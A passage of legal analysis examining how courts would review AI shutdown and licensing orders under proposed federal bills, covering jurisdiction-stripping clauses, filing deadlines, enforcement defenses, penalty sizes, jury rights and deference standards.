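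The clearest disagreement comes from within the Fifth Circuit. In 2023, in *Collins v. Department of the Treasury*, another panel held that a similar clause in a 2008 housing-finance law barred a claim under the APA but not a constitutional claim, because Congress had not explicitly mentioned constitutional claims. Burgess relied on that conflict in *Appellee/Cross-Appellant Cornelius Campbell Burgess's Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, and also argued that review after the final order would come too late. The court denied rehearing in March 2026, and none of its active judges asked for a vote, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Burgess v. Whang* (2026) order. Its judges were hardly hostile to structural claims, since the full court had sided with Michelle Cochran before her case reached the Supreme Court as part of *Axon*.

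Wiener's reading fits *Axon*, which was about what Congress had implied in statutes that didn't address the question. But Justice Kagan also wrote that an appeal cannot undo the experience of a hearing before an unlawful judge. Burgess had already been through one such hearing, and his first appeal got him a second hearing, with the same recommended penalties, five years later. If Kagan was right about the injury, an express bar can leave a person with review that comes too late to prevent it. *Axon* did not decide whether the Constitution allows that.

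Waiting at least preserves the claim. Frank Bonan, an Illinois banker, asked a Missouri district court to stop the FDIC's case against him and lost in January 2023. The FDIC later banned him from the industry and fined him $105,000. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit rejected his jury-trial claim in Scudder (2026), *Bonan v. FDIC*, but described the decision as a "close and challenging call", according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

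### What the FRONTIER Act's exception gains and costs

Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, Congress could probably make Tamarack wait for a final order before arguing that the Secretary's office is unlawfully structured. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require that, because section 8(k)(7) makes an exception for constitutional claims.

Allowing courts to hear structural claims early gives the sponsors some protection for the rest of their review clause. A judge who believes that these claims need an early hearing can hold one without striking anything down. Government lawyers also don't have to defend a bar on these claims during an emergency, when the judge might be tempted to find the whole clause invalid.

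The tradeoff is losing control over which court hears these claims, because the exception refers to "a court of the United States", which includes every federal district court. A developer in Texas, for example, could ask a federal judge there to suspend a provisional order.

The government would answer that a Texas judge may decide the constitutional claim but may not suspend the order, because section 8(k)(2) reserves that power for the court in Washington. The developer has the better argument, because the exception overrides everything in the subsection and a court with power over a claim can normally grant a remedy for it. Congress could keep the exception and close this gap by sending the preserved claims to the district court in Washington as well.

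The banking law does nearly the opposite. It delays structural claims but gives a bank ten days to ask a district court to suspend a regulator's temporary cease-and-desist order. A banker whom the regulator has suspended from office gets the same chance. Under the FRONTIER Act, Tamarack could challenge the Secretary's constitutional position immediately but would have to wait for a final order before a court considered whether the agency had tested the wrong model. The banking law's arrangement would usually be more useful to a developer that has just had to switch off a working product.

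### When no court is left

Judges read a bar on review more narrowly if it seems to leave a constitutional claim with no court to hear it. In *Johnson v. Robison* (1974), a conscientious objector who had done civilian service instead of fighting wanted the education benefits that Congress gave to veterans. The statute made the Veterans' Administration's decisions "final and conclusive" and barred courts from reviewing them. The Supreme Court held that the bar did not apply because Robison was challenging a choice Congress had made in the statute, not a decision by the agency. It then heard his claim and ruled against him on the merits.

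In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Central Intelligence Agency had dismissed an employee with excellent reviews after he told it that he was gay. Its director said this posed a security threat but would not explain how. The statute let the director dismiss anyone whenever he considered it advisable in the national interest, so the Court held that the employee could not bring an ordinary claim under the APA, but it allowed his constitutional claims. The Court wrote that if Congress wants to bar constitutional claims, "its intent to do so must be clear", because a law that bars every court from hearing them would raise a serious constitutional question.

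Justice Scalia dissented. He thought it plainly untrue that every constitutional violation must have a remedy in court, and pointed to sovereign immunity, an old doctrine that leaves some violations without one.

*Elgin*, the case of the dismissed tax employee, later limited this clear-statement rule to statutes that bar every court from hearing a claim. The rule does not apply when Congress only moves a claim to another court, so it did not help Burgess.

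It might help Tamarack if a provisional order lapsed after 45 days and the company wanted to claim retaliation, which the exception probably doesn't cover. The government would argue that Congress very clearly barred review, since it wrote in section 8(k)(1) that "no court shall have jurisdiction" and preserved only certain constitutional claims. By listing those claims, Congress seems to have excluded the rest.

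Tamarack can use the precedents to respond, though *Robison* helps it little because the company is attacking the Secretary's decision rather than the statute. The claim in *Webster* attacked an official's decision, but the statute there had no express jurisdictional bar. A judge could also avoid the constitutional question by stretching the word "authority" in the exception to cover retaliation. Judges have stretched statutes further than that to avoid leaving a claim with no court to hear it.

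The Fifth Circuit has been less willing to do this. In *Zummer v. Sallet* (2022), an FBI agent claimed that the bureau had suspended his security clearance in retaliation for his speech. The court acknowledged that he had no meaningful way to get his constitutional claims reviewed, but still held that the district court could not hear them. It relied partly on the president's constitutional power over clearances. The Secretary of Commerce would have a weaker argument, since the power to shut down a private company's model would come from Congress.

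### *Ralls* and claims about procedure

A court can sometimes enforce an express bar and still hear a complaint about how the government reached its decision. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that examines foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. The statute said that the president's "actions" and "findings" in such cases were not subject to judicial review.

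In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that this wording did not clearly bar a due process claim, because Ralls was challenging the procedure and not the president's judgment about security. The government had taken the company's property without showing it the evidence, and the court held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified part and respond to it.

That ruling did not give Ralls its wind farms back. The president could have considered Ralls's response and ordered the same sale, and the two sides settled in 2015. When Congress rewrote the statute in 2018, it kept the bar on judicial review of the president's actions and sent other challenges to the D.C. Circuit.

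Tamarack could use *Ralls* during a provisional order if Commerce skipped a required step. Section 8(e) requires notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too imminent to wait. If the explanation were a single sentence, Tamarack could argue that it was challenging the missing procedure, not the order. But the bar is broader than the one in *Ralls* because it forbids courts to "suspend" or "limit" a provisional order on any ground outside the exception. At most, a judge would probably make Commerce disclose its evidence while the model stayed off.

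### Can Congress close every court?

The Supreme Court has mostly read statutes narrowly to avoid deciding whether Congress can bar courts from hearing constitutional claims. The Constitution lets Congress decide which lower federal courts exist and what cases they hear. Supporters of strong bars argue that the power to create those courts includes the power to limit them. Opponents answer that Congress must use this power, like all its others, without violating constitutional rights. They can cite *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), in which the Court struck down an express bar on suits by prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. That decision depended on the Constitution's special protection for people challenging their detention, which a software company doesn't have.

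The Court has been more specific about laws that interfere with how judges decide a case. After the Civil War, owners of property the government had seized could recover its value if they had been loyal, and the Supreme Court had treated a presidential pardon as meeting that requirement. Congress then told the courts to treat most such pardons as proof of disloyalty and to dismiss the owners' cases. In *United States v. Klein* (1872), the Court refused to apply the law because it dictated the result and weakened the president's pardon, although Congress had presented it as a limit on jurisdiction.

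*Patchak v. Zinke* (2018) left it uncertain how much of *Klein* survives. David Patchak had sued over the Interior Department's decision to acquire land near his Michigan home for a tribe's casino. While his case was pending, Congress passed a law ordering federal courts to dismiss any suit about that land. Four justices, led by Justice Thomas, upheld the law as an ordinary limit on jurisdiction. Two others agreed with the result only because they read the law as restoring the government's immunity from the suit. Chief Justice Roberts and two more justices dissented because Congress had decided who would win a single case.

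Neither AI bill raises this problem, since their review clauses would apply to future orders against any developer. A later law could raise it if, for example, Tamarack was winning its case and Congress added a sentence to a spending bill ordering courts to dismiss all suits about Tamarack's model. Under Roberts's dissent, Congress would be deciding the case itself. Under Thomas's opinion, Congress could probably do this for a statutory claim like Patchak's, but he wrote that such laws must still comply with the rest of the Constitution, so a free-speech claim would be harder to bar.

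### Orders that plainly exceed the law

A challenger with no constitutional claim may still argue that the agency has done something its statute forbids. The leading case is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). The National Labor Relations Board had placed professional employees in the same bargaining unit as other workers without first giving the professionals the vote the statute required. The statute provided no way to review the board's decision at that stage, but the Supreme Court let a district court set it aside because the board had violated a specific prohibition.

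Courts have kept this exception very narrow. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), Judge Katsas listed three requirements: the statute must bar review by implication rather than expressly, the challenger must have no other way to get review, and the agency must have plainly violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute.

The first requirement would defeat most such claims against a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, because that act expressly bars review. The second would defeat most of them under the Kill Switch Act, because that act provides for a petition to the D.C. Circuit. The exception matters more under the existing export-control law, which exempts the Commerce Department from the APA's review provisions but does not completely bar court review.

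Changji Esquel ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, in western China. In 2020 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which cuts foreign companies off from American exports, because the department believed the mill used forced labor. Changji denied this. It also argued that the statute tells Commerce to list companies for reasons such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, and mentions human rights only in other provisions.

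Katsas rejected the argument because a catch-all provision lets Commerce take "any other action" needed to carry out the law. Changji had used standard rules of interpretation to argue that this provision should not make the specific one redundant. Katsas wrote that those rules can settle an ambiguity but cannot produce the clear prohibition the test requires. He also gave the government extra deference because the case involved foreign policy. Changji said Commerce had broken its own regulation by listing the company without "specific and articulable facts", but Katsas doubted that breaking a regulation could ever meet the test.

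The court described this standard as even harder for challengers than *Chevron* deference to agencies, which the Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright*. In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) considers that change particularly worrying for Commerce's export bureau, which relies on broad terms such as "national security". The change may not help companies like Changji much, because *Loper Bright* interpreted the APA's section on judicial review, which does not apply to the bureau's export-control decisions, and the justices did not expand this type of claim in *NRC v. Texas*.

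### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models soon led to a case of this kind, brought by an Anthropic customer. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued the government in the Washington district court on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the company had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and described the model as integral to its platform. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction.

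Commerce lifted the order a week later, and there appears to be no public report of a ruling in the case. The reversal gave Legion what it wanted and probably made its main request moot, meaning a ruling would no longer change anything. Legion could try to continue the case by showing that Commerce was likely to issue a similar order again.

On an ordinary reading of the law, Legion had a respectable argument. The order rested on export controls, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether letting someone use a model exports anything. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. The export bureau had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of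 a model's ability by training its own model on enough of the answers.

*Changji Esquel* would have made the case much harder for Legion to win. Legion's strongest arguments relied on Commerce's regulations and its past explanations of them, and Katsas doubted that violating those is enough to meet the test. Legion also argued that Fable's answers are "informational materials", which the emergency-powers law protects from government control. That protection is the kind of specific prohibition the test requires, but it is in a different statute from the one Commerce cited. A judge could accept that Commerce had probably misread its own rules and still let the order stand.

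The FRONTIER Act would exempt developers from this test when an official bypassed section 8. This would not help a customer such as Legion, because section 8(l)(3) allows suits only by "a frontier developer against which such an action is directed."

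## Filing deadlines, and whether an order can be challenged later as a defense

A developer with a right to judicial review can still lose it by filing late. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, and the FRONTIER Act allows 30 days to appeal from the district court. Short deadlines let the government and the public rely on a decision once the time has passed. If Tamarack, the hypothetical developer, misses a deadline, a judge may excuse the delay. Otherwise, to challenge the order, the company may have to disobey it and raise the challenge as a defense when the government seeks a penalty.

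### Which deadlines a court can excuse

A jurisdictional deadline limits the court's power, so the judge must dismiss a late case even if the government doesn't object. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a district judge mistakenly gave a prisoner 17 days to appeal when the law allowed 14. The prisoner filed on day 16, and the Supreme Court held that the court of appeals could not hear his appeal.

An ordinary deadline is less strict. The government loses its objection to a late filing if it doesn't raise it in time, and judges can often give more time to a challenger who was diligent but faced an extraordinary obstacle.

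Most deadlines for challenging an agency's decision are now treated as ordinary rather than jurisdictional. In *Harrow v. Department of Defense* (2024), a Defense Department employee contested a six-day furlough before the Merit Systems Protection Board. The board sent its decision to an old email address, and he missed the 60-day deadline to petition the Federal Circuit. The statute said that a petition "shall be filed" within that time. Justice Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that such mandatory wording does not make a deadline jurisdictional, and that Congress must clearly state that a late filing takes away the court's power to hear the case.

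One tax provision lets a taxpayer petition the Tax Court within 30 days and adds in parentheses that the court "shall have jurisdiction with respect to such matter". In *Boechler v. Commissioner* (2022), the Supreme Court found this wording too unclear to make the deadline jurisdictional, which helped a law firm that had filed a day late. As an example of clear drafting, the Court pointed to a neighboring provision, which says that the Tax Court "shall have no jurisdiction" to stop tax collection unless the taxpayer appealed on time.

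*Riley v. Bondi* (2025) applied the same approach to the 30-day limit for challenging a deportation order. It also shows that a deadline can pass before the decision a person wants to challenge has been made. The government ordered Pierre Riley deported in January 2021. He did not fight deportation itself, but asked not to be sent to Jamaica, where he feared that a drug kingpin would kill him. An appeals board refused his request in 2022, and he petitioned a court three days later. The Supreme Court held that the 30 days had started with the 2021 order, so he was more than a year late. But because the limit was not jurisdictional, the government could choose not to enforce it.

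Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer "may request review" in the D.C. Circuit by filing within 60 days. The U.S. House of Representatives draft does not tie that limit to the court's power to hear the case, so the limit is almost certainly an ordinary deadline. Tamarack still cannot count on an extension, because a federal appellate rule bars courts of appeals from extending the time to challenge an agency order unless a law authorizes it. *Harrow* did not decide whether that rule also prevents judges from excusing a late petition.

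The 30-day limit in the FRONTIER Act is more dangerous. It governs an appeal from one court to another, like the limit in *Bowles*, so it is probably jurisdictional. Parties normally have 60 days to appeal a civil case involving the federal government, so a lawyer for either side could file a month late out of habit.

A developer faces less risk from delaying its first suit under the FRONTIER Act. The bill sets no deadline for that suit, and the U.S. House draft treats each renewal of a final order as a new order that a court can review. The developer can also apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

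### Yakus and the wartime price rules

Whether a developer may disobey an order and challenge it later as a defense depends largely on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Soon after the United States entered the Second World War, Congress created an Office of Price Administration to hold down inflation and let its head, the Price Administrator, set maximum prices that he judged "generally fair and equitable".

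A seller who objected to a price rule had 60 days to file a protest with written evidence. The Administrator had to act within 30 days of the protest or 90 days of issuing the rule, whichever was later. A seller who lost could go to the Emergency Court of Appeals, a special court of existing federal judges, and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The Emergency Court could cancel an arbitrary or unlawful price rule but could not suspend it while the case was pending.

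Several Massachusetts meat sellers ignored this procedure. Within eight days of a new regulation on wholesale beef, they were knowingly charging more than it allowed. The 60 days had run out by the time they were indicted. At trial they offered evidence that even an efficient wholesaler would lose money at the official prices, but the judge refused to admit it, and juries convicted them.

The sellers first argued that Congress had unconstitutionally given its lawmaking power to the Administrator. Chief Justice Stone disagreed because Congress had stated its purpose, set standards for the prices and required the Administrator to explain them, so a court could tell whether he had followed instructions. A developer making the same argument against either House bill would get a similar answer, since both bills define the danger or incident that must exist before an official can act.

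Stone then held that the sellers could not defend themselves by arguing that the price rule was invalid. The statute gave the Emergency Court and the Supreme Court "exclusive jurisdiction to determine the validity" of price rules, and its next sentence said that no other court could even "consider" their validity. He found that this did not deny the sellers due process, because they had passed up an adequate chance to object. Stone also gave weight to the emergency, since litigation in 85 district courts could have left price controls in force in one city and suspended in another, and nobody could have undone the resulting inflation.

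The arrangement did not violate the right to a jury either. The jury decided whether the sellers had willfully broken the price rule, and the Emergency Court could decide without a jury whether the rule was valid.

Stone did not decide whether a defendant could argue that a price rule was unconstitutional on its face, or whether the government could convict someone who was still diligently pursuing a protest. He also wrote that a defendant who had been given no opportunity to protest could raise that on appeal.

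Justice Rutledge dissented. EBSCO's *Yakus v. United States* summarizes his position as allowing Congress to limit the courts' role in reviewing agencies, but requiring that any court it involved be able to judge the constitutionality of the law it applied. Rutledge thought Congress could keep a case away from a court entirely, but could not make that court convict someone without letting it consider whether the government had acted lawfully. Stone answered that another court had been available to decide that question. His answer is convincing for a seller who skipped the protest, but less so for one who reasonably didn't know about it.

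A few months later, Congress softened the rule by letting a defendant take an objection to the Emergency Court during the prosecution if the objection was in good faith and the defendant had a reasonable excuse for not having protested.

### How later cases narrowed Yakus

The Clean Air Act similarly bars criminal defendants accused of violating an "emission standard" from challenging the standard's validity. In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), the government prosecuted a Detroit demolition company for breaking a federal rule that required it to wet and remove asbestos before tearing down a building. The company argued that instructions on how to demolish a building were not an emission standard. The Supreme Court let it make that argument and agreed, which ended the prosecution.

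Justice Powell joined the majority but doubted that the bar was constitutional. He thought it "totally unrealistic" to expect small contractors across the country to notice every new federal rule in time to challenge it.

Tamarack could use *Adamo* against a final order under the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary may issue a final order only while a provisional order is in effect, and only after ruling on any timely hearing request from the developer. If the provisional order had already lapsed, Tamarack could argue that the later document was not a final order, whatever its title. The government would respond that Tamarack was actually challenging the order's validity. Tamarack's argument would be strongest if the dates made the defect obvious.

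*United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987) concerned deportation orders, which are aimed at particular people. The government charged two Mexican men with the crime of returning to the United States after deportation. At their group deportation hearing, the immigration judge had failed to explain their options properly, and they had given up their appeals without understanding what they were losing. The Supreme Court held that the government could not use the deportation orders to prove the crime, because the flawed hearing had denied the men any meaningful court review. It distinguished *Yakus* mainly because the meat sellers could have gone to another court.

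### What Congress has to write

Justice Kavanaugh drew these cases together in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025). A medical practice had sued a healthcare company over unsolicited fax advertisements. While the case was pending, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that the law did not cover faxes received through online services. The trial judge thought he had to follow that decision because the Hobbs Act lets only a court of appeals "determine the validity" of FCC orders. The practice had sought damages for a large class of recipients but ended up with $6,000 for 12 faxes.

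The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the trial judge should have interpreted the law for himself. Kavanaugh sorted review statutes into three groups. The Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the main hazardous-waste law expressly prevent defendants from challenging agency action in enforcement cases. A few laws expressly allow such challenges. Most, like the Hobbs Act, don't address the question, and defendants can still raise the challenge under those laws. Kavanaugh wrote that if Congress wants to prevent this, it "can and must say so".

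*Yakus* did not require a different result, because the price-control law in that case had a second sentence forbidding other courts to "consider" an order's validity, and the Hobbs Act has no such sentence. Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought that sentence only repeated what "exclusive" jurisdiction meant. She warned that under the majority's rule a company could fly plutonium across the country in violation of a nuclear safety rule and challenge the rule only if the government caught it.

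Kavanaugh replied that many companies would rather sue early than risk ruinous penalties. He added that barring the defense could violate due process, especially for a business that did not exist when the agency acted or had no reason to sue then.

The Kill Switch Act doesn't mention this defense. If Tamarack ignored a shutdown order and the Attorney General sued to enforce it, the company could probably argue that the order was unlawful, even after the 60-day filing deadline had passed. The bill allows that suit in any "appropriate district court", so a judge in San Francisco might decide a question that the sponsors apparently wanted the D.C. Circuit to answer.

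Tamarack would not be a sympathetic defendant, because the majority worried about people who could not have known they needed to sue, and the Secretary would have sent this order to Tamarack by name. But Kavanaugh's rule depends on what Congress wrote, and he noted that courts can review orders as well as general rules in enforcement cases. If Tamarack had already petitioned the D.C. Circuit and lost, it normally could not argue the same point again.

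The bill's silence therefore puts developers that obey an order at a disadvantage. A developer that obeys but misses the deadline may never get another chance to challenge the order, because the government has no reason to sue, whereas one that disobeys can still raise the challenge as a defense. The sponsors could correct this with a sentence like the one in the Clean Air Act, provided they also protected companies with a good reason for missing the deadline.

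### Prosecution under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8(k)(5) of the FRONTIER Act expressly bars challenges to a final order in "an action under subsection (m)", the enforcement part of section 8. This wording is probably clear enough to satisfy *McLaughlin* in a civil penalty case. A developer that received the order had a right to a hearing and could have sued in Washington, so it would be in a similar position to the meat sellers in *Yakus*.

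Tamarack might still get around the bar. The bill sets no deadline for the first suit, so a developer facing a penalty case could file its own challenge to the order. Both cases would be in the Washington district court, and Tamarack could ask for a ruling on its challenge first. The bar would then have little practical effect unless the judge thought the company had waited too long.

The bar's effect on a criminal case is less clear. Besides prison, a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, and anyone who willfully directs a violation faces the same penalties. The criminal provision is in subsection (m), but lawyers usually call a criminal case a prosecution, and subsection (m) uses "action" only for civil suits. The Clean Air Act refers to "civil or criminal proceedings", which shows that Congress can name both when it wants to cover both. Tamarack's chief executive could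 therefore argue that the bar does not apply at her criminal trial, and judges normally resolve real doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favor.

If that argument failed, her sincere belief that the order was invalid probably would not be a defense. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a tax case, the Supreme Court held that a person who honestly misunderstands the law might not be acting willfully, but someone who knows what the law requires and considers it unconstitutional takes the risk of being wrong.

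The government would have the most trouble with a provisional order. Suppose the chief executive keeps the model running for three days after receiving one, and Commerce lets the order lapse without issuing a final one. If read literally, section 8(k)(1)'s ban on reviewing provisional orders would let the government imprison her for disobeying an order that no court had been able to examine. *Yakus* does not support that, because the meat sellers could have gone to court, and *Mendoza-Lopez* weighs strongly against it. A trial judge would have good reason to let her contest the order.

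Some companies might also learn of an order too late to challenge it. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order covers later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. If a company other than the original developer made one of those models, Powell's concern about people who never had a fair chance to object would apply to that company.

### Penalties too large to risk

A right to raise a defense is of little use if the penalty for losing would destroy the company. The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Ex parte Young* (1908). Minnesota had cut railroad rates and threatened railroad employees with large fines and up to five years in prison for charging more. The companies could test the new rates only by breaking the law. The Court held that penalties severe enough to scare a company out of going to court have the same effect as forbidding it to sue, and it found those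 provisions unconstitutional whether or not the rates were fair.

The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case. Disobeying an order for that long could bring penalties of up to $4 billion under the Kill Switch Act, which sets a maximum of $20 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's daily maximum for a single violation is $10 million.

| Days of disobedience | Kill Switch Act maximum | FRONTIER Act maximum for one continuing violation |
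|---|---|---|
| 45 | $900 million | $450 million |
| 90 | $1.8 billion | $900 million |
| 200 | $4 billion | $2 billion |

A company that barely met the Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold of $500 million a year would owe a full year of that revenue in fines after 25 days. But a developer earning more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would take in more each day than it could be fined, and might treat the fine as a cost of staying open. Congress therefore has a reason to set a high maximum fine.

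These totals are maximums. The Secretary would have to consider the company's good faith and degree of blame, and the government would be unlikely to let a model it considered dangerous run for 200 days while fines built up. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge who found a violation would have to order compliance, and the government would not need to prove irreparable harm.

The government's main reply to *Ex parte Young* is that a developer can comply and sue. *Yakus* supports this, since the meat sellers could have stopped selling beef and filed a protest without risking any penalty. The Kill Switch Act allows the same choice. Tamarack could switch off its model and petition the D.C. Circuit on the same day, so a court would probably uphold the Act's penalties.

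Complying would still be expensive for Tamarack. A wholesaler who stopped selling beef at a loss at least avoided that loss, but Tamarack would give up a profitable product and could not recover the lost profits if it won. *Ex parte Young* protects access to a court but does not guarantee that a company can obey an order without hardship. Whether a court should suspend the order while the challenge is pending is a separate question.

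The reply fails for most claims against a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, because a developer that complies still cannot sue until the order is final. The developer can ask the Secretary for a hearing, but for up to 45 days it would have to obey or risk huge fines and prison, with no ordinary way to seek court review.

Congress could fix this without lowering the maximum fine. Federal hazardous-waste law lets the Environmental Protection Agency order a company to clean up a site, delays court review of the order and authorizes daily fines for refusing. The D.C. Circuit upheld that system in *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), largely because only a court can impose the fines, and the court can excuse a company that had sufficient cause to refuse. An AI law could include the same excuse, which would protect a developer with a serious objection but not one that only wanted to keep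 selling.

### Who decides the fine

The Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary impose penalties after a hearing inside the department, which may violate the Seventh Amendment right to a jury in civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had used its own hearing process to fine a hedge fund manager and his firm $300,000 for fraud. Six justices held that the manager was entitled to a jury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the most important factor was that civil penalties punish people, and punishment was historically a matter for courts with juries. The SEC's claim also closely resembled fraud cases that juries had long decided.

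The U.S. Supreme Court limited that reasoning in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.*, decided in June 2026. The FCC had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies paid and then argued that they should have had a jury.

The carriers lost eight to one. Chief Justice Roberts explained that an FCC penalty order does not oblige anyone to pay. The commission cannot seize assets, charge interest or use an unpaid order against a company in its other proceedings. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and a jury then hears the whole case from the beginning. The SEC, by contrast, could collect Jarkesy's fine by taking money from his wages or tax refund. Justice Thomas agreed about the jury right but would have returned the carriers' money because they had paid it believing in good faith that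 they had to.

The Kill Switch Act has none of the features that saved the FCC's system. It does not guarantee a new trial, and general debt-collection laws might let the department collect a penalty without one. The government could argue that no jury is needed because disobeying an AI shutdown order has no counterpart in the old common law. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument for workplace-safety fines in 1977, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision. But the justices now read that exception cautiously, so a developer would have a good chance of getting a jury.

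The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the problem by requiring the Attorney General to sue for penalties in court. A jury could decide whether Tamarack had violated the order, but section 8(k)(5) would stop it from deciding whether the model had been dangerous enough to justify a shutdown. Tamarack could argue that this leaves the most important fact to the Secretary. The government would answer that the jury in *Yakus* also did not decide whether beef prices were fair.

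## Deferential standards of review

Under both House bills, a cabinet secretary would decide whether a model is dangerous, and a court would review that decision. The standard of review determines how closely the court examines it. Under either bill, courts would probably apply the APA's usual standards, which are much stricter about an agency's reading of a statute than about its reading of test results.

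### What each standard asks of a judge

Under *de novo* (fresh) review, the judge decides the question as if the agency had never decided it. Congress occasionally requires this for facts as well as law. A grocer that the Agriculture Department bars from accepting food stamps can get a new trial in district court. In freedom-of-information cases, judges decide for themselves whether an agency may withhold a document, but they still give considerable weight to officials' sworn statements about national security. A *de novo* clause in an AI law might therefore change less than developers hoped.

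Substantial evidence is the usual test for facts that an agency found after a formal hearing. The judge looks at the whole record, including the evidence against the agency, and asks whether a reasonable person could have made the same finding. A judge who thinks the finding is probably wrong may still have to uphold it.

The arbitrary-and-capricious standard requires a reasonable explanation and applies to the agency's reasoning and any facts it found without a formal hearing. In a 1984 D.C. Circuit opinion, then-Judge Antonin Scalia concluded that this standard and the substantial-evidence test require the same amount of factual support. The main difference is that substantial evidence has to come from the hearing record. Replacing one standard with the other in an AI law would therefore matter less than adding or removing a formal hearing requirement.

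Congress can also require more deference than either test does. Under immigration law, courts must accept officials' findings of fact unless the evidence would compel any reasonable decision-maker to disagree.

### One license denial, four questions

Suppose a licensing law lets an agency refuse a license to train a model that "would probably be able to carry out a serious cyberattack without meaningful human help". The agency may also grant a license with conditions. Tamarack, a hypothetical developer, applies to train a model using ten times the computing power it used to train its current one.

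Agency staff run the current model through 40 simulated attacks, and it completes 12. They forecast that the new model would complete about 30 and estimate a 65% chance that it would cross the legal limit. The agency denies the license, and Tamarack disputes every part of the decision.

| Part of the decision | What Tamarack disputes | How a judge reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the limit (law) | Whether a person who approves each step gives "meaningful human help" | Fresh review |
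| Test results (fact) | Whether the current model really completed 12 attacks | Deference if a reasonable person could accept the evidence |
| Forecast (prediction) | Whether the larger model would probably cross the limit | The most deference |
| Denial instead of conditions (policy) | Whether training on isolated computers would have been safe enough | Deference if the choice was reasonable and the agency explained it |

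### The meaning of the limit

During the simulated attacks, a human operator approved each major step. Tamarack says this was meaningful help, but the agency says clicking "approve" doesn't count.

Before 2024, the agency would have had an advantage under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case. A judge first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question. If it hadn't, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over fishing regulations. Chief Justice Roberts relied on section 706 of the APA, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". The same section sets deferential tests for facts and policy but none for law.

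A judge may still learn from the agency's view. It deserves more weight if the agency reasoned carefully, adopted the view when the statute was new and has kept it since. An agency definition of human help that first appeared in Tamarack's denial letter would carry little weight.

Roberts also recognized that some statutes give an agency discretion to define a term, fill in the details of a program, or apply a flexible word such as "appropriate". One of his examples was a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a term the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines by regulation. Under such a statute, the judge decides where the agency's discretion ends and checks that the agency used it reasonably. If Congress had let the AI agency define "meaningful human help" by regulation, Tamarack would have to show that the definition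 went beyond anything the phrase could cover, or that the agency had reasoned badly.

The U.S. House draft of the FRONTIER Act clearly delegates this kind of power by letting the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the computing-power threshold for a frontier model by regulation. A court would probably defer to the Under Secretary on how far to raise the threshold, but would stop the Under Secretary from lowering it, because the power covers only increases. The draft gives nobody a similar power to define "material" or "impending" in its description of catastrophic risk, so a judge would interpret those words. Government lawyers might argue that the Secretary's power to make a finding includes some discretion over borderline cases. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) lists how to police such delegations among the questions that *Loper Bright* left open.

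Officials can also gain deference by presenting a dispute about a word as a dispute about facts. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a 2025 Supreme Court case about a railroad, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts decide what "detailed" means when a statute requires a detailed environmental report, but that which details a particular report needs is mostly a factual question for the agency. In Tamarack's case, a judge would decide whether approving a step can ever count as meaningful help, while the agency would get deference on whether this operator understood what she was approving.

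### Can Congress order judges to defer?

The Office of Senator Schmitt's *Post Chevron Working Group Report* (2025) includes a guide for congressional drafters that distinguishes delegation from deference. Congress delegates when it gives an agency power to make, interpret or enforce rules, and a court defers when it accepts the agency's interpretation without evaluating it. *Loper Bright* allows delegation but leaves open whether Congress can restore deference by ordering it.

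Some members of Congress want to put *Chevron* into statute, and the *Restoring Congressional Authority Act*, from the Office of Senator Wyden, would do so. The bill's supporters quote Justice Kagan's dissent in *Loper Bright*, which accused the majority of taking over every open question of regulatory law, "no matter how expertise-driven or policy-laden". Other members have proposed a statute requiring fresh review, according to the Cato Institute's *Whither Congress*.

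Congress wrote a narrower instruction on deference into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau shares the enforcement of consumer-finance laws with other agencies, and judges had often refused *Chevron* deference when several agencies administered the same statute. Under 12 U.S.C. 5512(b)(4)(B), courts must apply whatever deference they give the bureau's interpretations as if the bureau were the only agency in charge of those laws.

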